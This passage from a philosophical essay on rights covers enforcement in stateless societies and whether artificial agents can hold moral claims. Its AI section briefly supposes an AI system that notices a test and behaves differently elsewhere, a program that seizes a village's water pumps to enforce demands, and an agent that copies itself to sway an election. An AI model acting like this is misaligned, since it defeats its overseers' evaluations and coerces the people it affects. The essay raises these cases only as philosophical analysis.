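If the visitor takes food that the hermit has stored for the winter, the hermit's need for it could explain what is wrong, without any appeal to ownership. A better test would be a wooden spoon that the hermit carved and could replace in an afternoon. Many people would still say that the visitor should have asked before taking the spoon, because the hermit made it and uses it. That is a modest kind of property, and it doesn't imply that the hermit owns the whole valley or may leave his cabin to a nephew who has never been there.

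Part of this dispute may be about words, like part of the dispute about recognition. The Econlib post cites *Loving v. Virginia*, the 1967 case in which the Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage. A legalist might say that Mildred and Richard Loving had no right to marry before the ruling, but should have had one. If he agrees that Virginia wronged them by punishing their marriage, he differs mainly in vocabulary from someone who says they had the right all along.

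Natural-rights theorists also disagree about how anyone first comes to own things. Suppose Ada built the boat from driftwood. Locke holds that she owns her labour and makes the wood hers by mixing her labour with it, at least where she leaves enough wood of the same quality for others. Nozick asks why this isn't just a way of losing one's labour. If he poured a can of tomato juice into the sea, he would lose the juice without acquiring the sea. Hillel Steiner thinks everyone is entitled to an equal share of natural resources, so Ada might owe the others something for the wood.

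Critics take such disputes as a sign that there is nothing to discover. Thomson distinguishes two kinds of moral disagreement, using the death penalty as her example. Some people oppose it because they think it deters no better than a long prison sentence, and its supporters disagree. Evidence could settle that dispute. But people who agree on every fact could still disagree if some believe that a community must never deliberately kill a captive who can no longer hurt anyone and others believe that the worst murderers deserve to die.

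Disagreement of the second kind is a problem for anyone who thinks moral questions have answers, including people who believe in natural duties but not natural rights. Locke would add that people need a settled law partly because they disagree about the content of rights. That answer works when the law chooses among reasonable ways to protect a claim that people already have. It is less convincing about the driftwood, because if there was no fact about whether Ada had to share it, a legislature that decides the question gives her a right she did not have before. Kant's view is more plausible about such details, but this doesn't make Ada's claim against assault provisional.

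### A world without claims

In "The Nature and Value of Rights" (1970), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a place called Nowheresville, where people have no rights. To see what would be missing, he made it as good as he could in other ways. Its people are as kind as anyone could wish. They have duties, but only in the sense that morality or law requires certain acts, such as stopping at a red light, which they don't owe to any particular person. They even have an idea of what people deserve. A master may think a bonus would be a fitting reward for a good servant, but she has no grounds for complaint if he keeps the money.

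Finally, Feinberg allowed promises and property, but gave all the rights involved to a sovereign. If Ben broke his promise to Ada there, he would wrong the sovereign, not her. She could hope he would change his mind, or ask him to be kind, but she could not tell him he owed her the boat. Feinberg thought that people who never made claims on one another would lack a kind of self-respect, because someone who can make claims can face others as their equal. He suggested that to respect a person may simply be to respect her rights.

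Nowheresville shows that kindness and duties can't fully replace rights, but it doesn't show that rights exist before institutions. A defender of the recognition view could use it to argue the opposite. People learn together how to make claims, so perhaps the inhabitants would acquire rights by starting to make them. Feinberg's definition of a right as a valid claim helps to answer this argument, since he distinguished having a claim from making one. A baby can have a claim to food before she can ask for it, and her parents can have good reason to accept that claim before anyone speaks for her.

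### What an unenforced right can justify

Someone who accepts all this may still wonder what good a right is to Ada if nobody will enforce it. Thomson answers by listing what normally follows from her own right that nobody break her nose. Other people ought not to break it, and she may defend herself if someone tries. Anyone who does break it ought to pay her medical bills. There ought to be laws against breaking noses, and people ought to pass them if there are none. All of this can be true even where everybody ignores it.

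A right helps to justify self-defence, but it does not justify using any force that works. In one of Thomson's examples, a man hates the pink plastic flamingo on his neighbour's lawn and tries to smash it with a sledgehammer. The owner has a claim that he not smash it. But if she could stop him only by shooting him in the foot, she would have to let him smash it and seek compensation later. Thomson thinks people would have more freedom to use force if there were no legal system, but even then they would not ordinarily be permitted to kill a man to stop him stealing an apple.

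Her examples count against Kant's claim that having a right is the same thing as being entitled to compel others to respect it. The flamingo's owner has a right that she is not permitted to enforce at the time. Conversely, someone who reaches the only good spot on a public beach first may keep others from sitting there, although she had no claim to it. Still, a person who infringes a claim usually forfeits some of his own claims against interference. This explains why Ada may push Ben away when he attacks her, and why he may not push back.

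A third party may often step in for the same reason. If Ben attacks Ada, a stranger may hold his arms. If Ada has agreed to a boxing match with Ben, the stranger should leave them alone, even though Ben's punches are just as hard. Ada's consent makes the difference because she can waive her claim that Ben not hit her.

To discuss compensation, Thomson uses *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, which the Supreme Court of Minnesota decided in 1910. A steamship stayed tied to a dock during a violent storm and damaged the dock when waves drove the ship against it. The court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but still held the ship's owner liable for $500. Similarly, on the empty shore, it seems that if Ben breaks into Ada's hut to survive a blizzard, he does nothing wrong but owes her a new door. If he had only a general duty not to break doors, and the blizzard suspended it, it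 would be hard to explain why he owes Ada anything.

People have also claimed compensation for treatment that was lawful at the time. West Germany convicted about 50,000 men of homosexual acts before it relaxed its law in 1969, and its Constitutional Court had upheld the law in 1957. In 2017 the German parliament annulled the convictions and offered each man 3,000 euros per conviction, plus 1,500 euros for each year or part of a year in prison. A legalist who says that parliament created a new right to the money in 2017 still has to explain why it owed the money to these men in particular. The obvious explanation is that the state had wronged them decades earlier.

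Legalists find it easier to explain reform, because they can say that people ought to have rights the law doesn't yet give them. Thomson imagines a statute that lets people murder Jews and punishes anyone who tries to stop them. If legal rights depend only on which acts the law punishes, a murderer has a legal right against interference, but he has no right that could give anyone a reason to stand aside. A legalist can agree that people should repeal the statute, but he must also say what the victims may demand, and what their neighbours may do for them, until then.

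In the introduction to his collection *Rights*, the Argentine jurist Carlos Nino (1992) describes how people appealed to rights under the military regime that ruled his country from 1976 to 1983 and caused at least 9,000 deaths. Lawyers invoked rights that the regime's own laws recognised, and courts sometimes ordered officials to release prisoners. The lawyers and other opponents also condemned those laws for leaving out fundamental rights. Nino thought that this second kind of appeal won some changes and, more importantly, weakened the regime and hastened the return of democracy, even while the courts, the police and the army still belonged to the regime.

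## How societies without police or armies have protected rights

Medieval Iceland had courts and an elaborate body of law for more than three hundred years, but no police, army or king. Some arguments for the state, including Nagel's, assume that only a central authority with a monopoly of force can give people enough assurance. Historians and anthropologists can test that assumption against Iceland and other societies that had no such authority.

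### Iceland's courts without officers

Settlers in Iceland, most of them from Norway, founded a general assembly called the Althing in about 930. Each farmer followed one of a few dozen chieftains and could leave him for another. The chieftains made the laws and appointed the judges, 36 to each of the four courts that sat at the Althing. A case deadlocked if six judges disagreed with the rest, so in about 1005 the Icelanders added a Fifth Court that decided by simple majority.

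Medieval Iceland's courts had nobody to carry out their judgments. A man who won his case had to collect what he was due himself, with whatever help his relatives and chieftain would give him. Gogłoza's *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* describes a system in which private people made, judged and enforced the law. Even after a killing, it was up to the victim's family to sue. Friedman, who has studied Iceland and defends private protection in general, points out that in this sense all Icelandic law was civil law.

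Many cases ended in payment. *Njal's Saga*, a thirteenth-century narrative set about three hundred years earlier, gives some idea of the amounts. The wives of two friends, Njal and Gunnar, quarrel and start having each other's men killed. Gunnar pays Njal twelve ounces of silver for a servant. When Njal's wife has one of Gunnar's men killed in return, Njal hands back the same silver. The price for the next victim, a free man, is a hundred ounces.

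A defendant who ignored the court risked outlawry. The lesser kind meant three years abroad. A full outlaw lost his property, nobody could lawfully feed or shelter him, and anyone could kill him without owing his family anything. He might fight off the people who came for him, but Friedman explains that every injury he did them would lead to another case against him, adding to his debts and his enemies.

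A farmer with few friends could transfer his claim to someone stronger. In another saga, *Eyrbyggja*, an old man called Thorolf wants compensation for slaves his son has killed, and he persuades the chieftain Snorri to take the case by giving him valuable woodland. Such transfers gave weak people some protection, since anyone who robbed a poor farmer might face a chieftain in court. But this protection was expensive, and a farmer could bargain for it only while several chieftains were competing for his support.

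Others had much less protection. Slaves had owners who could claim compensation for them. According to *Eyrbyggja*, after women brought a case over a chieftain's killing and got a poor result, the country's leaders barred women and boys under sixteen from prosecuting killings. The surviving law collection, *Grágás*, allowed people to castrate vagrants and imposed no penalty if the vagrant died.

By the early thirteenth century a handful of families had acquired most of the chieftaincies. They fought one another with armed followings until the Icelanders accepted the king of Norway as their ruler between 1262 and 1264. Friedman estimated that the rate of killing in those last violent decades was about the same as the United States murder rate in the 1970s. He had to rely on deaths recorded in the sagas, which cover chieftains more fully than farmhands, so the true figure may well be higher.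 Still, the legal system had lasted three centuries without an executive.

### Feud and compensation among the Nuer

The Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, had no judges. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among them for about a year in all during the 1930s and described their disputes in *The Nuer* (1940). He thought that, strictly speaking, they had no law, because no one had the authority to give a verdict or the power to enforce one. But they did have generally accepted rates of compensation, such as ten cattle for a broken leg.

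When a man killed someone, he went straight to the home of a ritual specialist whom Evans-Pritchard called the leopard-skin chief. The dead man's relatives could not attack him there, but they kept watch in case he left. After some weeks the chief found out how many cattle the killer's family owned, and then asked the victim's family to accept cattle as compensation. They were expected to refuse at first, because settling too eagerly would dishonour the dead man. The chief kept pressing them and might threaten to curse them. They could eventually accept out of respect for him without seeming weak. The killer's kin usually handed over forty to fifty head of cattle, in stages.

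The leopard-skin chief had no men to enforce a settlement. His mediation worked because both families had reason to fear a feud, and because many people had relatives or in-laws on the other side. The anthropologist Max Gluckman later emphasised such divided loyalties in explaining how feuding societies keep the peace. For smaller wrongs, a man with a good claim might take a cow from the debtor's herd. He was more likely to succeed if his neighbours agreed with him and his kinsmen were ready to fight. A man with few kinsmen might never get the cow, even if his claim was just as good.

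Distance also affected whether families paid compensation. People in the same village needed one another's help and usually settled. Families in distant sections of a tribe were much less likely to pay each other, and their feuds could go on for years. Evans-Pritchard used compensation to mark where a tribe ended, because people owed it for killing a fellow tribesman but not for killing an outsider. The Nuer regularly raided their Dinka neighbours for cattle and captives without thinking they owed the Dinka anything.

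His account is also imperfect evidence about life without a state, because colonial troops had attacked the Nuer only a few years before he arrived and the government was introducing its own courts. Some of what he describes is based on what people told him they used to do, and they probably made it sound more orderly than it was.

### Turkana warriors and their age mates

Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, collected more systematic evidence on raiding among the Turkana of northern Kenya. Several hundred Turkana warriors, many of them strangers to one another, may walk for days to take another people's cattle. Every warrior would like a share of the cattle without fighting for it, and no officer can order him to fight. Mathew and Boyd wanted to know why enough of them fight anyway.

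Mathew did the fieldwork over nine and a half months between 2008 and 2010. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, the surrounding settlements were too dangerous, so she and her assistants interviewed nomadic herders visiting a market town. They left out Turkana who had settled there. According to *Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation* (2011), a news report on the research, they questioned 118 men, who described 88 recent raids. In 43 per cent of the raids, at least one warrior deserted before the fighting, and in 45 per cent someone behaved badly enough during the fighting to deserve punishment. These figures measure how often misconduct occurred, not how often the community punished it.

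A coward or deserter first faces criticism. His age mates, men born within a few years of him who herd and fight together, then discuss the case. They may tie him to a tree and beat him, or make him give up a prized bull. Even with that threat, men have a serious reason to run, because a warrior on a large raid has, on average, about a one per cent chance of dying. Mathew and Boyd conclude that punishment is at least part of what keeps these raids going. Critics replied that warriors had selfish reasons to punish men who put their lives at risk, and also to go raiding, since it brings cattle and status. The warriors' motives matter for theories about how cooperation evolved, but they matter less for whether rights depend on courts, police and armies, because the warriors enforced the rules without being employed by a state.

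The Turkana have rules about who may punish a coward and how. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, gave Turkana adults short stories about a warrior who sees another man's cowardice. They disapproved of the warrior if he did nothing, and disapproved even more if he punished the coward too severely or punished an innocent man. They also thought it wrong for him to act without consulting others, or to punish if he didn't belong to the group responsible for punishing. Rawls wanted fair trials so that people who obey the law can feel safe, and the Turkana have a version of this safeguard without courts. However, these were answers to invented cases, and Mathew found no reports of anyone actually being sanctioned for failing to punish a coward.

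The same study covered adultery, which is closer to a private claim, held by the offended husband and his clan. The clan may beat the other man and seize some of his animals. Clan members often helped to pay the bride price, so they may regard the offence as partly against themselves.

Turkana norms also do not protect the outsiders whom the Turkana raid. *Combat stress in a small-scale society suggests divergent evolutionary roots* (Zefferman and Mathew, 2021) reports that the Turkana strongly condemn raiding one another, although the group has hundreds of thousands of members. Toposa herders across the border in South Sudan get no such protection. The Turkana are not safe either, since the Toposa raid them too. In the border area that Zefferman and Mathew studied, combat accounts for about half of all deaths among adult men. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between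 cultural groups*, which covers the Turkana and three other Kenyan peoples, notes that communities sometimes agree to share pasture and water and to stop stealing each other's animals. But when such an agreement breaks down, there is no authority over both sides to restore it.

### Stray cattle in Shasta County

People also settle disputes themselves where a state exists and would help. Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, studied how neighbours in Shasta County, in northern California, deal with a rancher's cattle straying onto someone else's land. Most of the county is "open range", where a rancher generally doesn't owe the owner of unfenced land anything for accidental damage. The county's elected board can "close" the range in an area, after which ranchers there must pay for such damage.

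The economist Ronald Coase had argued that if bargaining took no money or effort, changing such a rule would not affect how many cattle people kept or what fences they built, because neighbours would strike a new bargain. Ellickson found that closing the range made no difference to fences, but this was because people ignored the law and followed their own norms, not because they bargained. Learning and using the law was more trouble than a stray cow was worth.

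By those norms, a rancher is responsible for his animals even on open range, where he isn't legally liable. A landowner who finds a strange cow in his garden telephones its owner, who is expected to apologise and fetch it. Neighbours put up with some of this and keep a rough mental account of who owes whom, which includes favours such as looking after a stray for a week or mending more than one's share of a fence. A rancher who falls too far behind hears that people are talking about him. If gossip doesn't work, the victim may threaten the animals and eventually harm them, though that is illegal. Victims demand money only late in a dispute, and they rarely sue.

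In most cases the neighbours both judged and enforced, punishing an offender by damaging his reputation or castrating his bull. This works between people who expect to live side by side for years and have many small dealings. It worked badly against Frank Ellis, a rancher whose cattle strayed so often that his neighbours petitioned the county, unsuccessfully, to close the range around Oak Run. A motorist who hits a cow on the highway has no ongoing dealings with its owner, and such cases more often went to insurers and lawyers.

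Ellickson presents strong evidence against what he calls legal centralism, the belief that the state is the source of all the rules people live by. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of the book he based on this research, notes that he sometimes allows for the law's influence on informal order. *Your Book Review* describes an odd form of this influence, in which cattlemen acted on mistaken beliefs about what closing the range did, and some gave up their grazing leases in closed areas. Shasta County also had a sheriff. A landowner could threaten a neighbour's bull without much fear that the neighbour would burn down his house, but we can't tell from Ellickson's findings how much of that confidence came from the police.

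### Somali customary law after 1991

Somalis had no state police after January 1991, when rebels overthrew the dictator Mohamed Siad Barre and the central government collapsed. Many of them relied on customary law, or *xeer*, which is much older than the Somali state. The anthropologist I. M. Lewis described it in *A Pastoral Democracy* (1961). Each man belongs to a group of relatives, from a few hundred to a few thousand men, who have agreed to pay and receive compensation together. Elders from the two groups in a dispute meet to decide the case. The traditional compensation is a hundred camels for killing a man and fifty for killing a woman.

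Under *xeer*, Somali customary law, a violent man's whole group has to pay for the harm he does, so his relatives have reason to control him or hand him over. If they refuse to pay, the victim's relatives may take revenge. Andre Le Sage's *Stateless Justice in Somalia* (2005) describes how much depended on the groups' relative strength, since a powerful clan could ignore a claim from a weak one. Women did not sit among the elders who judged their cases, and a family might settle a rape by marrying the victim to her attacker. Islamic courts with their own militias also judged cases in Mogadishu and elsewhere.

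The best-known defence of Somalia's stateless period is Leeson's *Better off stateless* (2007), which compares eighteen indicators from the last years of Barre's rule with figures for 2000 to 2005. Leeson found that nearly all of them had improved. Infant mortality, for example, fell from 152 to 115 deaths per thousand births, and extreme poverty from 60 to 43 per cent of the population. But adult literacy fell from 24 to 19 per cent, and school enrolment from about 13 to about 7 per cent.

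Leeson compares stateless Somalia with Somalia under Barre, and his comparison depends heavily on that choice. Barre had nationalised land and most major industries, made "gossip" a capital offence and given his secret police legal discretion to kill and torture. By the late 1980s the government spent less than one per cent of national income on economic and social services. Leeson accepts that a properly limited government may well be better than none, but he claims that a sufficiently predatory one can be worse, and the figures make that plausible.

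They also leave out the years between the two periods he compares, including the year after the collapse, when war and drought killed some 300,000 people. Some of the later improvement may come from foreign aid, money sent home by emigrants, and mobile telephones, which also spread through countries with governments. *Somalia after state collapse* addresses part of this problem by comparing Somalia with other African countries, but it warns readers to treat all the data with "extreme caution". National figures usually include Somaliland in the north-west, which declared independence in 1991 and built its own government, police and courts. None of the eighteen indicators, which include infant mortality, measures how well rights were protected, such as how often herders got stolen camels back.

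Leeson's data stop in 2005. At the end of 2006, Ethiopian troops entered Somalia to help a transitional government drive the Islamic courts out of Mogadishu. Leeson blames the renewed violence on the attempt to restore central government. That explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because elders who could settle a killing between two clans could not stop a foreign army.

### Countries with police but no army

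Costa Rica has courts and police but no army. Its provisional government dissolved the army after a short civil war in 1948, and the constitution of 1949 bans a permanent one. Costa Ricans sue one another, vote governments out and challenge laws before a constitutional court, and they have not needed soldiers to do so. About twenty other countries, most of them small, also have no standing army. One is modern Iceland, which, unlike medieval Iceland, has a police force.

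Costa Rica has faced foreign threats since abolishing its army. Armed exiles invaded from Nicaragua in December 1948, within weeks of the abolition, and again in 1955. Both times Costa Rica appealed to the Organization of American States, and in 1955 the United States sold it four fighter planes for a dollar each. In 2010 Nicaraguan soldiers occupied a disputed wetland on the border. Costa Rica took the case to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in its favour in 2015. In 2018 the court ordered Nicaragua to pay about 379,000 dollars for the damage, and Nicaragua paid it.

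The last case is striking because the International Court has no police. But Costa Rica also has a defence treaty with the United States, so it depends partly on armies that other countries pay for. Its experience suggests only that a country can run courts and police for generations without its own army if it has allies or unusually restrained neighbours. It also shows that armies have little to do with ordinary crime. Costa Rica had about 900 homicides in 2023, a national record and roughly 17 for every 100,000 people. It needed better policing, which an army would not have provided.

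### Violence with and without a state

Hobbes's defenders can also cite death rates from war. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker collected estimates for 27 stateless societies and found an average of 524 war deaths a year per 100,000 people. He put the rate for the whole world in the twentieth century at about 60, even counting genocides and man-made famines. If these figures are anywhere near right, a person's claim not to be killed was far less secure without a state.

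Many anthropologists doubt that the samples are representative. Brian Ferguson reviewed Pinker's archaeological cases in 2013 and argued that they over-represent sites where people had died violently. The living groups in such lists include both nomadic foragers and farmers who fight over land, and observers often arrived after colonial settlers, traders or guns had changed how people fought. Zefferman and Mathew note that firearms replaced spears among the Turkana from the late 1970s and probably made raids deadlier.

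Homicide rates are also hard to measure in small populations. The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded 22 killings over about fifty years among some 1,500 !Kung foragers in Botswana. This comes to 29 a year for every 100,000 people, about three times the American rate when he was writing. But in a group of that size, the rate is 67 in a year with one killing and zero in a year with none, so an observer who stayed for two years could have found a rate far above or below the long-term average.

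Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) examined 148 lethal events in 21 societies of nomadic foragers. In just over half, one person had killed one other person, often in a private quarrel. Nearly half of all the events came from a single Australian people, the Tiwi. These findings count against the idea that all stateless people live in a state of war. They are less reassuring about rights, because people were still being killed in private quarrels.

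The data support the claim that many stateless societies were far more violent than a peaceful modern state, but they are not good enough to give a reliable average. The Turkana figures would be alarming in any society. But a fair comparison also has to count the people whom states kill, since the danger to many Somalis in the 1980s came from the police.

### How far informal enforcement stretches

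All these informal systems depend on people finding out what others did and caring enough to respond. Both get harder as groups grow. Garfield and Glowacki (2023) suggest that conflicts may become more frequent in larger communities because people misunderstand one another more, have more information to track and have less in common. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* adds that the scope for cooperation declines with group size. Someone also has to punish offenders, which is tiresome and sometimes dangerous, so people would rather leave it to others.

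*Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) studied this last difficulty in the laboratory. When each player could punish the others, free riders still won. When players could transfer their power to punish, cooperators who disliked punishing gave it to those willing to use it, and cooperation held up. This looks like evidence for a sovereign, but the transfer is also somewhat like Icelandic farmers choosing a chieftain, since they could later withdraw their support.

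Among the Turkana, punishment by age mates helps hold together raiding parties of several hundred, and the norm against raiding one another covers the entire people, so it is hard to set a firm limit on the size of group in which informal punishment can work. Mathew suggests that laboratory subjects may be bad at punishing one another because they come from countries where officials do it for them and informal rules have weakened. This is a reasonable guess. But although half a million Turkana share the norm, the men who punish a violator are age mates who know him. This is not evidence that gossip and beatings could make strangers pay income tax in a country of fifty million.

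Informal systems can protect people from domination better than a badly run state can. *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that some small societies stay fairly equal because their members combine against anyone who tries to dominate them. People in these societies gain influence more by being respected than by being feared. Icelanders lost this protection from domination once a few families controlled the chieftaincies.

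### What institutions did in each place

*Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* treats enforcement as a matter of degree. At the minimal end, a third party punishes someone for breaking a commitment, whether or not anyone organised the punishment. At the other end is a modern tenancy agreement, backed by known penalties and publicly funded police. The cases also differ in which roles they fill besides creating rights.

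| | Who settled what people owed | What gave people assurance | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval Iceland | Judges whom chieftains appointed | Published law, allies and the threat of outlawry | The winner and his supporters |
| Nuer | The two families, with a mediator | Fear of a feud, and ties across families | Kinsmen, by seizing cattle or taking revenge |
| Turkana raids | Age mates after discussion | Known norms about cowardice and punishment | Age mates and the community |
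| Shasta County | The neighbours themselves | Years of dealing with one another | The victim, by gossip and reprisals |
| Somali *xeer* | Elders from both groups | Relatives' joint liability to pay | Each group against its own members, or the victim's group by force |
| Costa Rica | Courts | Law, police and foreign allies | Courts and police |

The table refutes the claim that only a state can enforce rights. It also counts against Nagel's assumption that people can't have enough assurance without a central monopoly of force, at least in populations the size of medieval Iceland's. However, every case in the table includes some enforcement, so none is an example of rights that nobody enforced. Someone who holds the enforcement view can accept all of this evidence and say that where there are no police, rights depend on kinsmen or neighbours to enforce them.

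Societies could separate settling disputes from enforcing the outcome more easily than defenders of the state often suppose. Icelandic judges decided cases that they had no means of enforcing, and a Nuer mediator could not even impose a decision. But this separation disadvantaged people without strong relatives. Outsiders were the hardest to protect without a common authority. A Toposa herder, for example, could not appeal to the age mates of the man who took his cows.

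Custom created some of these claims. A Turkana warrior has no claim to a particular share of the captured cattle until his companions have a rule for dividing them. Even then, he may have no moral right to any of them, since they were taken from someone else. An Icelander could collect silver for a dead slave, and in Somalia a woman's life was worth half as many camels as a man's. People enforced these claims, often quite effectively, but describing how they did so doesn't show whether they should have.

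The Gosha, a farming minority in southern Somalia, lost land to Barre's allies in the 1970s and 1980s, and some became serfs on their own farms. After the state collapsed, militias from stronger clans took more of their land, and thousands of people fled to Kenya. The enforcement view implies that a Gosha farmer had no right to his fields in either period, because neither officials nor elders would get them back for him. The natural-rights view implies that the government and later the militias violated the same right. People on both sides can agree about who took the land, when, and who failed to stop them.

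## Whether artificial agents have moral claims that no law recognises

People disagree about whether an artificial agent can be wronged at all, whereas even someone who denies that a Gosha farmer had a right to his fields will accept that other people can wrong him.

Suppose a computer program still runs a workshop on the empty shore. The company that built it has dissolved, and no state governs the place. The program can hold a conversation and carry out plans over months. It offers to mend Ben's net if he promises to clean the sand off its solar panels. Ben promises, and the program mends the net, but he sails away without cleaning the panels. Did he owe the program anything, or did he only leave a machine dirty?

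### What each position implies

On the enforcement view, whether the program has a right depends on what it can enforce, not on what kind of thing it is. If it can enforce the bargain by locking up Ben's net until he cleans the panels, it may have a right. If it can't, it has no right, and neither would Ada in its place. Few people would welcome the results of this view. A program that took over a village's water pumps could enforce almost any demand and would thereby gain rights, like the elder's sons who take the best fish. A program that could suffer but couldn't make anyone stop hurting it would have no right against torture. An enforcement theorist can avoid the first result by also requiring rights to be morally justified, but then needs a theory of which agents can have justified claims.

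On the recognition view, the answer depends on what people accept. Darby would give the program a right if the villagers made a practice of keeping bargains with it and did something about people who broke them. Valentini thinks norms bind us because we must respect the commitments of the people who support them. A village norm about bargains with machines might therefore bind Ben even if nothing could be good or bad for the program, but if he broke it, he would seem to wrong the villagers more than the program.

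Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, argues that people should recognise some artificial agents as right-holders because they already do so for group agents such as corporations, which aren't human either. An agent in the basic sense represents how things are, has a goal for how they should be, and acts to achieve it. It doesn't need to be conscious, as long as we can interpret its behaviour as rational. Since even a thermostat comes close to meeting this definition, Laukyte also requires an agent to interact with others, to be fit to bear responsibility, and to count as a person.

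This argument from consistency goes further than the recognition view. If people would be mistaken to refuse recognition to an agent that meets the conditions, the agent has some claim to recognition before anyone grants it. The comparison with corporations is also weaker than it looks, because someone who cheats a corporation takes money from its shareholders and staff, while the program on the shore has no such people behind it.

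A Kantian could extend the innate right to freedom to the program if it really set its own ends, because Kant grounds dignity in the autonomy of "every rational nature". Its claim to have the panels cleaned would then be provisional, like Ada's claim to her boat. The scope of the program's innate right is less clear, because Kant divides innate from acquired rights on the assumption that agents have bodies of their own. Ada's innate right covers her body, which nobody else can own, but a program runs on hardware that somebody may have bought. If Ben owns the computer, he seems entitled to switch it off, but perhaps he isn't if the program has a right to freedom.

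On the natural-rights view, the program can have claims without any law or custom if it has whatever feature natural rights are based on. Locke's argument that people belong to God because God made them counts against the program having such claims, since by similar reasoning it would belong to the people who made it. The interest theory requires that things can go better or worse for the program. *A Theory of Justice* (§77) treats the two moral powers, the capacities for a conception of one's own good and for a sense of justice, as enough for having claims. Kantians and natural-rights theorists therefore both need to explain which beings can have claims, and philosophers disagree about whether such a being has to feel anything.

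### Sentience as the basis of claims

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Many philosophers think a being without sentience has no moral claims, because nothing that happens to it can matter to it.

Cass Sunstein argues in *Who Has Rights?* that the capacity to experience emotions is both necessary and sufficient for having rights. On his view, an AI system that only mimics sadness or joy has no rights, and one that protects itself has no more rights than an aeroplane that does the same. If a system really felt emotions, it would have moral rights and ought to have legal ones, including at least a right to be free from cruelty and abuse. Sunstein starts from a footnote in which Bentham asks of animals, "Can they suffer?", and widens the question to include pleasure, boredom and other emotions.

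In the same footnote, Bentham writes that only tyranny could have withheld rights from animals. This seems to conflict with his view that natural rights are nonsense, since it suggests that animals deserved rights before any law granted them. He could reply that their suffering was a reason to create rights, just as hunger is a reason to find bread.

Sunstein offers his view as a picture he hopes readers will find congenial, without claiming to prove it, and says that no observation could settle which picture is right. His view explains why nobody wrongs a rock by breaking it. It is less clear why feeling should be the only thing that counts when an agent can make agreements, keep them and object when others break them.

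### Persons who feel nothing

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) argues that an agent could be a person without having any experiences. It relies on *Political Liberalism* (1993), in which Rawls asks how citizens who will always disagree about religion, morality and human nature can share principles of justice. Rawls wanted an idea of the person that all reasonable citizens could accept whatever their deeper beliefs, so he describes persons by what they need to be able to do as citizens. On this account, an agent has the standing of an equal citizen if and only if it has the two moral powers. In *A Theory of Justice*, he had left open whether the powers were necessary for equal standing.

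The first power, the capacity for a sense of justice, involves understanding principles of justice, applying them and acting from them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no reason why a system without feelings could not do the first two, which are matters of knowledge and judgement. Acting from principles is more difficult, because Rawls contrasts it with acting in accordance with them. They answer that Rawls worries about citizens who obey only while it benefits them, since such citizens will stop when circumstances change, so the commitment needs to survive the change. Researchers could test this by checking whether a system applies the same principles when it is in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system might notice the test and behave differently elsewhere.

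This account explains well why Rawls cares about the distinction, but it may count too much as a sense of justice. It includes software that intercepts rule-breaking actions among the mechanisms that could make a system's commitment robust. If a guard caught Ben's arm whenever he reached for someone else's boat, Ben would reliably never take one, but nobody would credit him with a sense of justice. The principles have to guide the agent's own choices, and reliable conduct alone doesn't show that they do.

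The second power is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, or a view of what makes one's life worthwhile. A person's conception need not involve feelings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar imagine an artist who cares about the work and not at all about being happy. An artificial agent devoted to science could use money to buy computing power, and basic liberties to protect its research from interference. Rawls doesn't weigh citizens' claims by how intensely they want things, so it shouldn't matter if the agent's wants have no intensity.

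A critic will say that nothing is good or bad for such an agent, any more than it is good for a spreadsheet to show a profit. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that on several respectable theories, well-being doesn't require feelings, and that a conception of the person meant for everyone can't rule those theories out. They are right that the critic relies on a disputed theory, but the example of the artist is weaker evidence than they suggest. Although she is indifferent to her happiness, she still experiences her work, and the critic can say that this is why its success matters to her.

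Training shapes what an artificial agent values, so perhaps its ends are not its own. Parents and schools also shape children's values, but Rawls still regards adults as autonomous because they can revise what they were taught. An artificial agent would likewise need to be able to revise the values it acquired in training to count as autonomous.

### Whether to add a sentience requirement

Someone could accept all this and add that persons must also be sentient. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue against this by imagining an agent with both moral powers that receives an upgrade and becomes about as sentient as a shrimp. If persons had to be sentient, the upgrade would take the agent from the moral status of a chair to being the equal of any citizen, which seems far too large a change for such faint feeling. However, a small change can have large effects when it supplies the last thing missing,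 as when one extra vote turns a defeated bill into a law. A sentientist could say that feeling makes the agent's other capacities matter, even though a shrimp's feelings matter little by themselves.

If rights required a high degree of sentience, people with unusually faint emotions might not qualify. Grading rights by degree of sentience would produce something like a caste system. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also think it insulting to make people prove to the state that they have an inner life.

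Their strongest argument concerns artificial agents with both powers that have worked alongside people, kept to the principles of justice, and could use a share of what they helped to produce. People then tell these agents that they will get nothing because they do not feel. A sentientist might compare them to a tractor, which gets no share of the harvest, but unlike a tractor, they can ask for a justification. The only one on offer is a claim about their inner lives that nobody knows how to verify. This counts heavily against someone who confidently excludes the agents, but less against someone who admits that she doesn't know whether they are persons.

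Howells-Whitaker and Lazar set out four ways to respond if such agents become possible.

| Response | What it involves | Their main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | Keep Rawls's political conception but require sentience | It builds a disputed doctrine into a conception meant to avoid them |
| Reject | Adopt a different account of persons that excludes these agents | It gives up justifying the account to all reasonable citizens |
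| Extend | Count them as persons on the same terms as human beings | It ignores how different their lives would be |
| Rethink | Count them as persons, but work out afresh what they and human beings owe one another | None that they think decisive, though most of the work remains |

They tentatively favour the fourth. An artificial agent might copy itself a thousand times before an election and merge the copies afterwards, which would make it hard to apply the rule of one person, one vote. Rawls also assumed that people are roughly equal in strength, vulnerable to one another and short of resources, so that all of them have reason to cooperate. An agent that could run on many computers at once and needed only electricity might have much less reason to cooperate, even if it were able to do so fairly.

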